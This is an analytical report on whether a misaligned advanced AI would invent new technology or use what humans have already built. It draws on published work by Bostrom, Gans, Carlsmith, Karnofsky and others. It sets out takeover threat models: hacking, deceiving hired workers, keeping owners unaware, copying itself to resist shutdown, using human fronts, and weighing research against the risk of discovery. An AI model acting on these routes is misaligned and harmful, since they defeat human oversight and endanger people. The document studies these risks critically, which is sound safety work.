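# Would an advanced AI invent new technology or use what humans have already built?

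## What is meant by inventing and by using what exists

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that pursues a goal over many steps will usually need things it does not start with, such as computing power, money, materials and people's work. It can try to get them by inventing better technology or by using what humans have already built. Some people who study the risks of AI expect that a future system could have goals its makers never intended. Whether such a system invented technology or used what exists would affect how soon it became dangerous and what people would notice beforehand.

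An AI could get more computing power by designing a better chip, renting servers from a cloud company, paying people to build it a data centre, or breaking into someone else's machines. Only designing the chip depends on finding out something that nobody knows yet. The data centre would be a new building, perhaps a huge one, but the contractors would build it with methods they have used before.

Inventing means spending resources to create a new kind of method, tool or machine, so making another copy of an existing one does not count. Using what exists means reaching a goal through existing industry, labour, software and institutions. It takes three forms. In permitted use, the owner has already given the AI access, as when a developer assigns servers to a system for its work. In a purchase, the owner or worker agrees to an exchange. Seizing means gaining the use of something against its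 owner's will or without the owner's knowledge.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrated the range with a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would help it, as would money for chess books and tutors, so Omohundro infers that it would have reason to break into computers and rob banks. His list of ways to take resources from others runs from trade through manipulation and theft to domination and murder. He also lists new methods for using resources, such as solar and fusion energy, and gains in efficiency, such as a better chess search algorithm. He does not rank taking resources from others against finding better ways to use them. Manipulation is hard to classify. An owner who gives a password to a caller posing as a colleague has agreed to share it, but hardly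 to what follows. This report counts that as seizing, because the owner does not know who is gaining access.

### Technological perfection

An AI might seek better technology even if its final goal were something unrelated, such as playing chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent system might care only about counting grains of sand or computing digits of pi. That makes its final goal hard to guess, but some of its intermediate goals may be easier to predict. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to find the same intermediate goals useful. Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these goals because achieving them raises the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of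 situations. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources.

A commentary on Bostrom's argument from the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, likens these goals to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "good tricks" in evolution. Eyesight is one, since unrelated species arrived at it again and again because it helps nearly everywhere. The comparison should not suggest urges. Omohundro spoke of "drives", and Bostrom objected to the word: filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal among people today, and nobody feels a drive to do it. (The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the thesis itself.)

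Bostrom calls the goal of better technology "technological perfection." At its simplest, it means "seeking more efficient ways of transforming some given set of inputs into valued outputs." A software agent might value algorithms that run its mental functions faster on the same hardware. An agent that needs to build things might value engineering methods that produce a wider range of structures more quickly and reliably, using less material and energy.

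That definition covers better methods from any source. An agent improves its technology whether it writes a faster algorithm, licenses a rival's or steals it. So technological perfection is a reason to have better methods, and inventing is one way of getting them. In the formal model in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), the universe consists of regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and the actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it has put there. Those actions may use up resources or produce new ones. A technology is one more resource, and it lets the agent turn certain inputs into certain outputs, whether the agent developed it or took it from somebody. The model also implies that the agent trades and cooperates only as long as that gains it more than taking the resources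 by force or other means. Benson-Tilsen and Soares claim this only to the extent that such simple models apply to reality.

Bostrom qualifies his argument by noting that an agent must weigh the benefits of a technology against its costs, including the costs of obtaining it, learning to use it and integrating it with the technologies already in use. He adds that a technology has no value apart from a social setting and somebody's aims. For example, mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who foresaw the ruin of their craft may still have had good reasons to oppose them. The IEET commentary concludes that an AI may have little inclination toward technological perfection if a less efficient method reaches its goal and saves enough in costs. How the costs compare in a given case depends on prices, time and the risk of failure.

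Bostrom's strongest case concerns a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom considers a superintelligent agent that faces no significant rival and can set policy for the whole world. He argues that such an agent would have reason to perfect whatever technologies help it shape the world as it wants. He expects these to include self-replicating spacecraft, and he thinks molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing by very small machines, with atomic precision) would be useful for an extremely wide range of goals.

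The argument is easiest to accept for a singleton, because it has time and nobody can interrupt its long projects or carry off the results. It also owns everything in effect, since asking permission, buying and seizing amount to the same thing when no owner can refuse. An AI that still shares the world with governments, companies or other AIs is in a different position, and Bostrom concedes that the possible presence of other powerful agents complicates the reasoning in ways not yet fully understood. Rivalry can also push an AI towards invention. Bostrom notes that the pressure of an arms race, which is a reason for developing technology today, would not act on a singleton.

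Even a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped, and in a footnote Bostrom gives five reasons why.

- It may foresee no use for the capability.
- Development may cost too much for what it would bring, either because the technology would never serve the singleton's ends or because the singleton discounts the future so steeply that investment does not pay.
- It may have a final value that requires it to stay away from certain lines of development.
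- It may doubt its own stability. A world government might avoid technologies that would make rebellion easier, or cheap weapons of mass destruction that would be in many hands if the government fell apart.
- It may have bound itself earlier not to develop something, and the commitment may still hold when breaking it would be convenient.

Cost bears most directly on the choice between inventing and using what exists, because an agent can often avoid development costs by taking a finished product. An agent has reason to avoid a capability that is useless or threatens its own stability, whether it would invent that capability or acquire it. If a value or an earlier promise forbids developing a technology, its terms determine whether the agent may still acquire it. A pledge not to develop a weapon, for example, may or may not cover buying one. Promises probably matter more to an agent with rivals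 than to a singleton. Bostrom remarks elsewhere in the paper that an agent may miss out on good deals if potential partners cannot trust it, which gives it a reason to make its commitments visible and binding.

### Three borderline cases

Statisticians have drawn a similar line for more than half a century, because governments want to know how much their economies spend on research and development (R&D). They use the test in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), which counts work as R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. For a business, novelty means findings that are new to the firm and not already in use in its industry. Copying, imitation and reverse engineering don't count, so by this test an AI that worked out a competitor's secret chip design from a finished chip would be using what exists. Uncertainty means that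 nobody can determine the result, the cost or the time in advance.

The OECD treats human input as inherent to creativity and requires a researcher on every R&D project. Read literally, that would mean an AI working alone could never do R&D, whatever it discovered, so the requirement for human involvement has to be dropped before the test can be applied to AI.

Suppose an AI writes a script out of existing software libraries. In a loose sense it has made a new tool. But the OECD excludes from R&D any software that developers create with existing tools and known methods, while it includes new algorithms based on new techniques and original methods of encryption. By that standard the script is a use of what exists. However, *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft annex to the OECD's manual, counts routine code as part of a research project if the project could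 not go ahead without it. Its example is a program that makes a piece of laboratory equipment record the data for an experiment. The manual also allows that combining small software projects, none of them R&D alone, may create real technological uncertainty. So one has to classify the whole plan before classifying any single step in it.

Refitting a car plant to make robots can reuse the building but still require a new production line. Tesla provided an example in October 2026, with people rather than an AI in charge. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports that the company had begun making its humanoid robot, Optimus, in factory space in Fremont, California, that used to produce cars. According to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, Tesla cleared the old vehicle line in 46 days and sized its replacement for a million robots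 a year. Elon Musk, the chief executive, had warned that the robot needed an entirely new production line and about 10,000 different parts, as the Turkish outlet Habertürk's *Tesla Optimus insansı robotu Fremont fabrikasında üretime başladı* reported. The hands remain the hardest part of the design. Tesla claims to have proven that its manufacturing process suits a commercial product, while ETV Bharat notes that mass production will take more engineering work.

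Under the OECD's rules, most tooling up belongs to production, and only the part that leads to new methods or better machinery is R&D. The first of a new line of nuclear power stations or icebreakers can be costly yet consist almost entirely of existing materials and technology, and the OECD counts only the extra cost that comes from its experimental character as R&D. By these rules, the floor space, standard equipment and bought-in components at Fremont are uses of what exists. The work on the hands is inventing, and so is devising any new production methods the engineers need.

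Ordinary language is worst at handling the case where an AI pays a human laboratory to run a new experiment, because the AI is both hiring and inventing. Whether the work is R&D depends on what the AI orders. In the manual, a routine blood test is not R&D, but a special programme of blood tests on patients taking a new drug is. An AI that orders the routine test is only a customer, while one that orders the programme is paying for new knowledge, even though humans do the lab work. The OECD treats software the same way in the draft annex, where code that a project needs counts whether the organisation writes it in-house or pays an outside firm.

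We therefore have to ask both whether the method is new and how the AI obtained the means. For the AI seeking computing power, the answers combine as follows.

| | With permission | By purchase | By seizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known method | Runs its work on the servers its developer assigned | Rents servers, or pays for a data centre of standard design | Breaks into someone else's machines |
| New method | Devises a faster algorithm on the assigned servers | Pays a laboratory to test a new kind of chip | Designs a chip on stolen computing time |

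### Order and proportion

Every entry in the lower row of the table uses something that exists. Inventors also need tools, materials and earlier inventions, and research on the history of technology suggests that they depend on them heavily. *The Superintelligent Will* treats better technology as a goal and leaves open how anyone reaches it. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), a study of United States patents, describes an invention as a set of new or existing technologies combined in a new way. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) presents a model in which combinations of components can become components of later combinations. In tests of the model on historical data from three domains, new technologies came from new combinations of existing ones. This evidence concerns human inventors, who had the technologies of their day around them. A very capable AI might need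 fewer intermediate steps, but it would still have to run its tests on some equipment.

Most real plans mix invention with existing technology, so it helps little to ask which an AI would choose. Plans can differ in how much they rest on steps whose outcome nobody knows in advance, and in whether those steps come early or late. The OECD's rule for icebreakers, which counts the extra cost of the experimental part and excludes the steel, offers a rough way to measure how much of a plan rests on such steps.

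The general theory does not settle whether an advanced AI would invent new technology first or start by renting, buying or stealing what exists, because that is a question about specific actions. Bostrom holds that one can predict that an agent will pursue the convergent goals, but not the specific actions it will take. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar point with chess, where a player facing a far stronger program can foresee the result but not the moves.

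Omohundro's reasoning supports both inventing early and acquiring existing resources early. An agent makes an efficiency improvement once and benefits from it for as long as it runs, so an earlier improvement is worth more. Resources are also worth more the sooner an agent has them, since it can use them for longer and keep others from getting them first. An AI with a fixed budget could spend its first month on a better algorithm, so that it gets more done in every server hour it rents afterwards, or it could rent as many servers as it can afford and leave the algorithm until later. The better choice depends on how much computation the algorithm would save, how hard it is to find, and how much computation the AI still has to do.

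## When inventing pays better than using an existing method

The AI with a fixed server budget faces an ordinary investment decision. Suppose an agent receives 100 units of input a year, which could be money, electricity or computing time. Existing methods turn each unit of input into one unit of output, so the agent can make 100 units a year for as long as it runs. Or it can spend half its budget on research for four years and develop a method that produces three units of output per unit of input.

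During the four years of research, the agent still puts 50 units a year into ordinary production, so it makes 200 units instead of 400. From the fifth year it makes 300 a year, 200 more than the existing method would give, so it breaks even at the end of that year. An agent that runs for only three years loses half its output by doing the research, while one that runs for ten years doubles it.

The break-even point moves to 8 years if there is a 50% chance that somebody finds the project just as the research ends and stops the agent, which then produces nothing more. The agent still makes 200 units during the research, but its expected output afterward falls from 300 to 150 a year. That is 50 more than the existing method gives, so the agent needs four years after the research to make up the 200-unit shortfall. If somebody found the project earlier, the agent would also lose some of the first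 200 units. This example assumes that only inventing is risky, which is reasonable if the agent has permission to use the existing method but less so if it is stealing. If the existing method carried the same 50% risk at the same moment, inventing would break even at 6 years.

The agent may be able to develop the new method faster by hiring existing laboratories. Suppose they halve the development time at the same yearly cost. The agent then gives up 50 units a year for two years, and the new method makes up that 100 in six months, so inventing breaks even at 2.5 years. Hired staff may reveal the project, but because development is faster, the agent could accept a 5-in-9 chance of exposure and still break even at 5 years, the same as a secret project with no risk of exposure. After that, the secret project does better, since it makes 300 a year for certain and the hired one makes 133 on average.

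One formula covers these cases. Let the agent spend a share s of its budget for D years on a method m times as productive, and let p be the chance that it survives to use it. Inventing breaks even at

T = D × (1 + s / (pm − 1)).

If pm is 1 or less, inventing never breaks even, however long the agent runs. If the new method is three times as good as the existing one, the agent needs a better than one-in-three chance of getting to use it. Even a much better invention helps an impatient agent only a little. A method ten times as good would break even at about 4.2 years instead of 5, because the agent gains nothing from it until it is finished.

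### Horizon and discounting

An agent's time horizon is how far ahead the results of its actions matter to it. The essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* lists an adequate horizon among the conditions for an AI to seek power at all, because the plan needs time to succeed and the power then needs time to serve the goal. An AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes has no use for a plan to take over the world that would take longer. Similarly, it has no use for research that would take too long to help with its goal.

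The choice can also depend on how much the agent wants. In the basic example, an agent that wants 500 units gets them in five years with either method, and an agent that wants fewer should use the existing one. However, a modest target may not keep an agent's plans short. Bostrom imagines an agent that has already made the 32 paperclips it was required to make. If it has nothing better to do, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck that there are really 32 and that they meet the specification.

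Discounting means valuing output less the later it comes, and it can rule out research even for an agent with no end date. In the basic example, research is worthwhile only if the agent values output four years away at more than a fifth of what it would value the same output at today. An agent that values each year's output at less than about 67% of the previous year's should therefore never start, since 67% is roughly the fourth root of a fifth. A yearly chance of being shut down has the same effect if the agent's actions don't change that chance. For example, research would not quite be worthwhile for an AI that doesn't discount future output but has a one-in-three chance each year of being replaced by its developer.

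An agent with a steep discount rate may still have reason to expand. Bostrom considers an agent that could launch one more self-replicating spacecraft 100 million years from now. Discounting makes the resources gained from that launch worth almost nothing today, but it shrinks the value of the resources spent on the launch by the same factor. Discounting makes a project less worthwhile when its returns come long after the resources are spent, as they tend to in research.

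### Gans's model of technology and power

In the example, the agent already has access to the existing method. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans modelled an AI that has to spend resources both to improve its technology and to gain power over what other people own. His AI is Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

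Gans borrowed his setting from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, who had described a "jungle" economy in which strength decides who gets what. He places people on a scale of strength from 0 to 1, and a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one holds. Using strength uses up no resources, and nobody can form an alliance. The lack of alliances makes things easier for the AI than in reality, where a robbery victim can call the police. If the AI is stronger than everybody and always has a use for more resources, it ends up with all of them.

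Gans then lets the AI improve its technology. It spends θ units of resources on research and can then extract r(θ) units in total, so it keeps r(θ) − θ. He assumes that returns to research diminish. The AI should therefore go on investing until r′(θ) = 1, which is the point where one more unit of research brings in just one more unit of resources. (If it runs out of resources to extract before that, it stops there.)

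For example, if r(θ) = 20√θ, spending 25 units on research lets the AI extract 100, for a net gain of 75. Spending 225 lets it extract 300, also for a net gain of 75. The net gain is largest at θ = 100, where the AI extracts 200 and keeps 100.

Power works in a similar way. When somebody first switches the AI on, it has no special means of taking anything, so it starts at strength 0. Reaching strength y costs c(y), and the cost rises at least as steeply at the top of the scale as at the bottom. If f(s) is what the person at strength s holds, then the AI gains the holdings of everybody weaker than y and pays c(y). It maximises

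(the sum of f(s) over all s from 0 to y) − c(y).

The AI climbs the scale until the next person's holdings, f(s), no longer cover the extra cost of overpowering that person, c′(s). Gans gives two sufficient conditions for it to reach the top and take everything. The first is that holdings exceed this marginal cost at every level, f(s) > c′(s). The second is that they exceed it for the strongest person, f(1) > c′(1), and never rise faster along the scale than the marginal cost does, f′(s) ≤ c″(s). The second condition implies the first, because if the gap between holdings and marginal cost never grows on the way up and is still positive at the top, it is positive at every level.

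The AI must also use resources it has already taken for each step, so it needs a way to start that requires none. Gans remarks that philosophers usually have the AI do this by persuading people or trading services with them. Access to existing industry is therefore important at the beginning, when the AI has few other options. Gans also treats gaining strength as a kind of innovation, which may lead to anything from new ways of trading to violence. The resources used to gain strength therefore go partly to research, even though the purpose is to get things that already exist.

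Suppose people hold 200 units between them, spread evenly over the scale, and c(y) = 50y². Full strength then requires 50 units, every person is worth overpowering, and the AI takes everything for a net gain of 150. If strength requires four times as many units, the AI stops halfway up the scale, where it uses 50 units to take 100, for a net gain of 50.

### Substitutes and complements

In this illustration, research is worth 100. If the AI must choose between research and existing industry, it chooses industry when industry is worth 150 and research when industry is worth 50. But if the gains from the two add together, it should do both, however much industry is worth.

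Economists call two things substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. If the gains from each add up, the two things are neither. Gans does not settle which case applies, because he drops technology from his equations when he analyzes power.

His reason for including technology suggests that the two can be complements. Making paperclips today requires certain metals and machines, so a paperclip AI with present technology couldn't use most of what it could take. It would have a reason to take everything only once research let it make paperclips from a wider range of materials. Bostrom likewise says that the value of resources depends on the available technology. But he also describes a substitute: an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge and intelligence of its own. In a footnote he mentions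 the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

In the break-even example, a closer connection to the human economy can encourage or discourage research, depending on what it provides. Suppose existing industry gives the agent more input, so that it has 200 units a year instead of 100, while research still uses 50 a year. The new method then applies to twice as much input, and inventing breaks even after 4.5 years instead of 5. Now suppose the agent's input stays at 100, but industry licenses it a method that yields 2.5 units of output per unit of input. The agent's own invention would yield 3, which is only a small improvement, so inventing takes 14 years to break even.

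### An AI that refuses to build a stronger one

In the first half of the paper, Gans's AI buys strength much as a factory buys equipment. In the second half, he assumes that it has to get strength from another AI, and his result changes completely. The new result depends on two assumptions. A1 is that an AI can improve itself only by employing one or more other AIs with specific goals. A2 is that gaining power takes an AI specialised in accumulating power.

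The paperclip AI is then in the position of a human about to switch on a superintelligence. Gans says that whoever switches on an AI has a control problem if the new AI has different interests, is stronger, and wants more resources than it could get from agents no stronger than the one who switched it on. A power-accumulating AI meets all three conditions. It would put all its resources into gaining more power, and the paperclip AI, which has strength 0, could not make it hand anything back. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, whereas it could have made some by leaving the power-accumulating AI off. Gans therefore concludes in Proposition 3 that, under A1 and A2, no AI will activate a power-accumulating AI unless it is itself power-accumulating.

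A research AI poses no such threat. It has no strength of its own, so the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it. By the same reasoning, the research AI won't activate a power-seeker either. The paperclip AI therefore invents as much as it likes and gets everything else by voluntary trade instead of seizing it. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI's existence cannot make humans worse off.

Gans first described the argument in a November 2017 Digitopoly blog post, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, and called it preliminary and nowhere near peer review. Gans published the paper in the journal *AI & Society* in 2026. Whether the argument should reassure anybody depends on A1 and A2.

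Gans supports A1 with the old economic idea that specialists outperform generalists. That would make building a specialist AI the faster way to gain power, but not necessarily the only way, as A1 requires. An AI that was afraid of its own specialists could accept slower progress and do the work itself. Gans also admits that he can't say whether an AI that reprograms itself could commit its later version to the original goal. If it could, there would be no separate agent to fear, and the conditions for taking everything would apply again.

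A2 requires a clear line between research and gaining power, and I doubt that the line holds, because the paper's own examples are close together. According to Gans, turning wood into metal suitable for paperclips is a research task, and pulling down existing buildings for their metal is a power task. Yet a machine that breaks buildings down efficiently would be a product of research, and an AI could use it on a building without the owner's consent. The line is probably even less clear for software, since an AI that is good at writing programs will tend to be good at finding their weaknesses. An AI might also gain power without any new AI, by hiring people or stealing passwords. KvmanThinking (2025), in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, a question posted to LessWrong, raised the possibility that an AI would find takeover easier than improving itself.

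One commenter in *AI and the paperclip problem*, a LessWrong discussion of Gans's argument, also objected that the AI has code that describes its goal, and copying code should be easier than turning human values into code. Another commenter replied that this code may not be in a separate module that can be reused. Gans's own answer is that even a power-seeker ordered to hand over what it takes could never be certain that its job was done, so it would keep itself running and go on gathering power in case it needed more.

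The other objection, which I find more damaging, is about risk. Suppose the paperclip AI can safely make a million paperclips, and a power-seeker that stayed loyal would bring it a trillion. If it cares only about the expected number of paperclips, it should switch the power-seeker on as soon as the chance of loyalty is better than one in a million. Gans's proof avoids this by assuming that betrayal is certain. According to the discussion, humans can also wait for somebody else to solve the control problem, because other people have roughly similar values, whereas the paperclip AI knows nobody else will build a paperclip maximiser.

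The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, calls Gans's assumptions highly debatable but reaches a similar conclusion without them. He argues that an AI has reason to fear any more capable system, even an improved version of itself with a copy of its goal. Suppose an AI earns credit only for the paperclips that it makes itself. A stronger AI with a faithful copy of that goal would earn credit only for its own paperclips, so the two would compete for the same steel. The problem would not arise in this form if the goal were to have more paperclips in the world, whoever made them.

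Salib thinks that whether an AI improves itself depends on the order in which its abilities emerge. An AI that can improve itself will do so if it cannot see the danger of a disloyal successor, or if it knows how to keep its successor loyal. He expects most AIs to see the danger before they can solve it, and so to hold back. Even if he is right, this rules out only one kind of invention, because an AI that fears a smarter successor still has no reason to avoid inventing a better battery, for example. Salib also notes that humans might build the smarter system anyway.

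### When taking beats trading or leaving alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask when an agent's best plan will include taking resources from a region it does not care about, such as the one where humans live. They define "seizing" resources as any action that enlarges the agent's pool of resources, which would include collecting sunlight that nobody owns. Their model has no penalty for gaining power and leaves out disloyal agents that the agent might create.

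Their central idea is the "cheap lunch", a series of actions that needs some resources to get going but gives them all back and produces something extra. Building solar panels is their example, since the panels repay the energy that went into making them. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's other plans if it needs only resources that those plans leave idle. From this they prove three theorems:

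- If a compatible cheap lunch exists in a region to which the agent is indifferent, at least one of its best plans takes resources there.
- If those resources also make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise get, every best plan takes them.
- The same is true of an agent that does care about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

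A toy example, the "Bit Universe", shows how thorough this can be. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1. It can burn a bit, destroying it, to gain a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to change a bit elsewhere. If the agent is indifferent to one region and enough zeros remain elsewhere, it burns every bit in that region, or all but one. If it cares about the region, it still sets the bits to 1 or burns them for energy. People living there would probably want the bits arranged differently.

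So leaving people alone is the best plan only if taking their resources costs more than it gains, or if the agent cares enough about them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reject the argument that a powerful AI would ignore Earth because space has more energy. An agent can take both, and a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. As for trade, they accept that it may be the easiest way to get resources from humans, but only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. (The next section takes up the case for trade.)

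In the model, compatibility corresponds to the distinction between substitutes and complements. Inventing and taking compete only if they need the same resources at the same time, and otherwise the agent does both. Since the model counts technology as a resource, taking can also supply the means of inventing, and inventing can supply the means of taking.

However, time hardly matters in the model, because only the final state of the universe counts. The agent also knows what its actions will do. It therefore has no reason to prefer a finished product to a slow research project that leads to a slightly better final state. The paper acknowledges that real systems would have to rely on approximations, and that the model does not show when a limited agent would start to behave this way. The model also covers other agents only as far as the agent can predict them, so it leaves out the disloyal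 specialist that Gans's result depends on.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to inferring what an agent will do from what would help it. Money would help with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The third theorem allows for such an agent, whose losses in the human region would outweigh its gains elsewhere. The disagreement is over how common such agents will be, which the theorem cannot settle. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals but thinks the claim may be of limited use for prediction.

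### What decides the matter

The table compares variants of the break-even example. The last column shows the minimum value that an agent with no end date must place on next year's output, relative to this year's, for inventing to be worthwhile.

| Variant | Break-even | Lowest value of next year's output |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 5 years | 67% |
| 50% chance of being stopped before the method pays | 8 years | 84% |
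| Hired laboratories halve the development time | 2.5 years | 45% |
| Twice the input at the same research cost | 4.5 years | 58% |
| A licensed method already yields 2.5 per unit | 14 years | 92% |

A long horizon and a low discount rate always favour inventing, and a risk that the research will get the agent discovered always counts against it. Access to existing industry is the only parameter that can have either effect. It encourages invention when it supplies laboratories, computing power or materials, and discourages it when it supplies a finished product nearly as good as anything the agent could devise. A large budget and many suppliers are therefore not enough to predict whether an AI will do research, because that also depends on what the suppliers sell.

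Real research is less predictable than the example, but uncertainty about how long it will take need not deter an agent. With exactly five years, an agent only just breaks even on the basic project, which is certain to take four years and yields 500 units. If the research is instead equally likely to take two years or six, the agent makes 1,000 units if it takes two and 250 if it takes six. The average is 625 units, so the uncertain project is better.

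The unit of time in the example is arbitrary. If the research took four weeks instead of four years, and everything else shrank in proportion, inventing would break even at five weeks. So an AI that expects its developer to replace it within a year could have good reason to write a faster algorithm but no reason to start work on a new kind of chip factory.

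## Hiring, buying and seizing what humans have built

An AI that expected to have little time might use existing technology instead of inventing its own. The mines, power stations, chip factories and data centres it would need already exist, and software and money give remote access to much of this industry. People will do the work that machines cannot if they are paid, and an AI could deceive those who would refuse if they knew who was paying. By this argument, an AI could gain great power without making any scientific discoveries.

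### The industry is already there

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that an AI could "productively piggyback on human infrastructure" until it developed something more advanced. It would run on existing computers and take control of existing industrial machines. It could then use today's robots to build better robot factories, or today's DNA synthesis laboratories to make its own biotechnology, until it could maintain and expand itself without human work. They wrote this in answer to the question *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

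Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think a superintelligence would use what humans have built as the first stage of a plan to develop new technology. An AI no better than a good engineer would need far more help to run somebody else's factory.

Existing industry is also rarely idle. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that computing power may be plentiful in an economy full of AI and still be in high demand, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. An AI that wanted a large share of the chips would have to outbid or displace their current users, some of whom would notice. Carlsmith adds that the world's infrastructure mostly suits humans, which gives them an advantage in a conflict with AI.

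### Access through software and money

Carlsmith lists ways a misaligned AI might gain power. He also lists limits, to show that an AI could seek power and still fail to get or keep it. Most of the routes use what already exists, and only the last one in the table involves inventing something new.

| Route | What it could bring | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Money, information, computing power, control of automated machinery | The defences of the day, which will also have improved |
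| Computing power | More copies of the AI, running faster | High demand, and the cost and time of making more chips |
| Money | Whatever money buys, including influence | The AI's starting position and its competitors |
| Automated infrastructure | Factories, laboratories, vehicles, power grids, weapons | How much of the world runs without workers by then |
| Human labour | Work that the AI has no machines for | How willing people are, and what part they still play in the economy |
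| Technology development | Better hardware, manufacturing and weapons | Time, laboratories, workers and physical experiments |

He also lists social influence, which covers politics, the law and the direction of research. The AI would develop technology when it needs something that is not yet available on a sufficient scale. He adds that scientific work and manufacturing can require noticeable facilities, so an AI in hiding has a reason to delay that work.

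According to Carlsmith, a misaligned AI would find automated infrastructure much easier to control, other things being equal, than infrastructure that needs human input and labour. A worker can refuse an odd instruction, ask a colleague about it or go home, while a machine follows its software. By the time such an AI exists, much more of the world's industry may be automated, which would leave more of it open to this kind of control even if the AI did nothing to speed up automation. The AI would not need to win over a workforce, but the owner could still cut the power, so the AI would have to keep the owner unaware or unable to act.

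Humans may willingly give an AI much of its access to what they have built. Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees that could design vaccines and cure cancer, and would do so if given the right incentives, but that might seize power in some circumstances. He thinks people would find it increasingly hard not to use them, because anyone who refused would fall behind competitors who used them. He also says an AI's main route to power could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services.

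Access is easier to get than to keep, though. In Carlsmith's example, a laboratory that notices its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down. An AI that has copied itself to an unknown number of computers is much harder to remove. Carlsmith also expects the world to have better defences by then, including AI systems that do what people want.

### Workers, human and copied

An AI without a body needs machines or people to do physical work. Carlsmith's list of ways to obtain human labour includes payment, promises, persuasion and threats. Payment looks the least troublesome, since people already take jobs from employers they have never met. Deceived workers may find out and stop, or go to the police, so a plan that depends on deceiving thousands of people for years is fragile. Deceiving a few people for a week may be less risky.

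Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, thinks the AIs themselves would supply most of the workforce. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he supposes that a company builds an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, without assuming superintelligence. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates both amounts, he calculates that the computing power spent on training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and research how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

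Karnofsky thinks people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off servers, but doubts that this would stop them. The AIs could recruit human allies to hold property and servers for them, so an authority checking the records would find a human owner. Karnofsky also doubts that a balance of power between many companies and governments would help if their AIs were willing to cooperate against people.

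Karnofsky openly assumes that AIs would, "for some weird reason", work together to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reason for other essays. The previous section's arguments that an AI has reason to fear other AIs count against this assumption, at least for copies that each want something for themselves. The numbers are also rough. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025, less than a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure, although they don't put much weight on comparing one instance with one person. Remote workers also can't do physical work. Hundreds of millions of them could write every program a steelworks needs, but someone would still have to replace the furnace lining.

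Karnofsky's essay supports a narrower claim than the last step of the case. He shows that a large enough population of AIs might win without superhuman intelligence, but those AIs would still invent weapons and more efficient ways of computing.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

A common objection to the whole case is that a conqueror needs more power than the rest of the world put together, which nobody can get merely by renting and stealing. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo disputed this in a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts. He used three conquests from the early sixteenth century:

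- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. He entered its capital as a visitor, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. By the final assault in 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies.
- Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised peace, ambushed the emperor and used him to give orders. Later the Spanish ruled through puppets, one of whom, Manco Inca, led a large rebellion. Their control was complete only in 1572.
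- Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control the trade of the Indian Ocean for Portugal by capturing its strategic ports. He usually had about a thousand soldiers and had largely succeeded by 1513. He too relied on local allies.

About 99 in every 100 soldiers on Cortés's side in the last battle in Mexico were local. He and Pizarro also took over the authority of emperors whom people were already used to obeying. Neither had to build an army or a government from nothing, and in that respect they are a good precedent for an AI that uses what already exists. Kokotajlo suggests that a takeover might look less like a war between humans and robots than like a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group would win, and by the end the advisers would be in charge. He thinks this might need no new physical technology, only better software for tasks such as piloting drones,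 analysing intelligence and writing propaganda.

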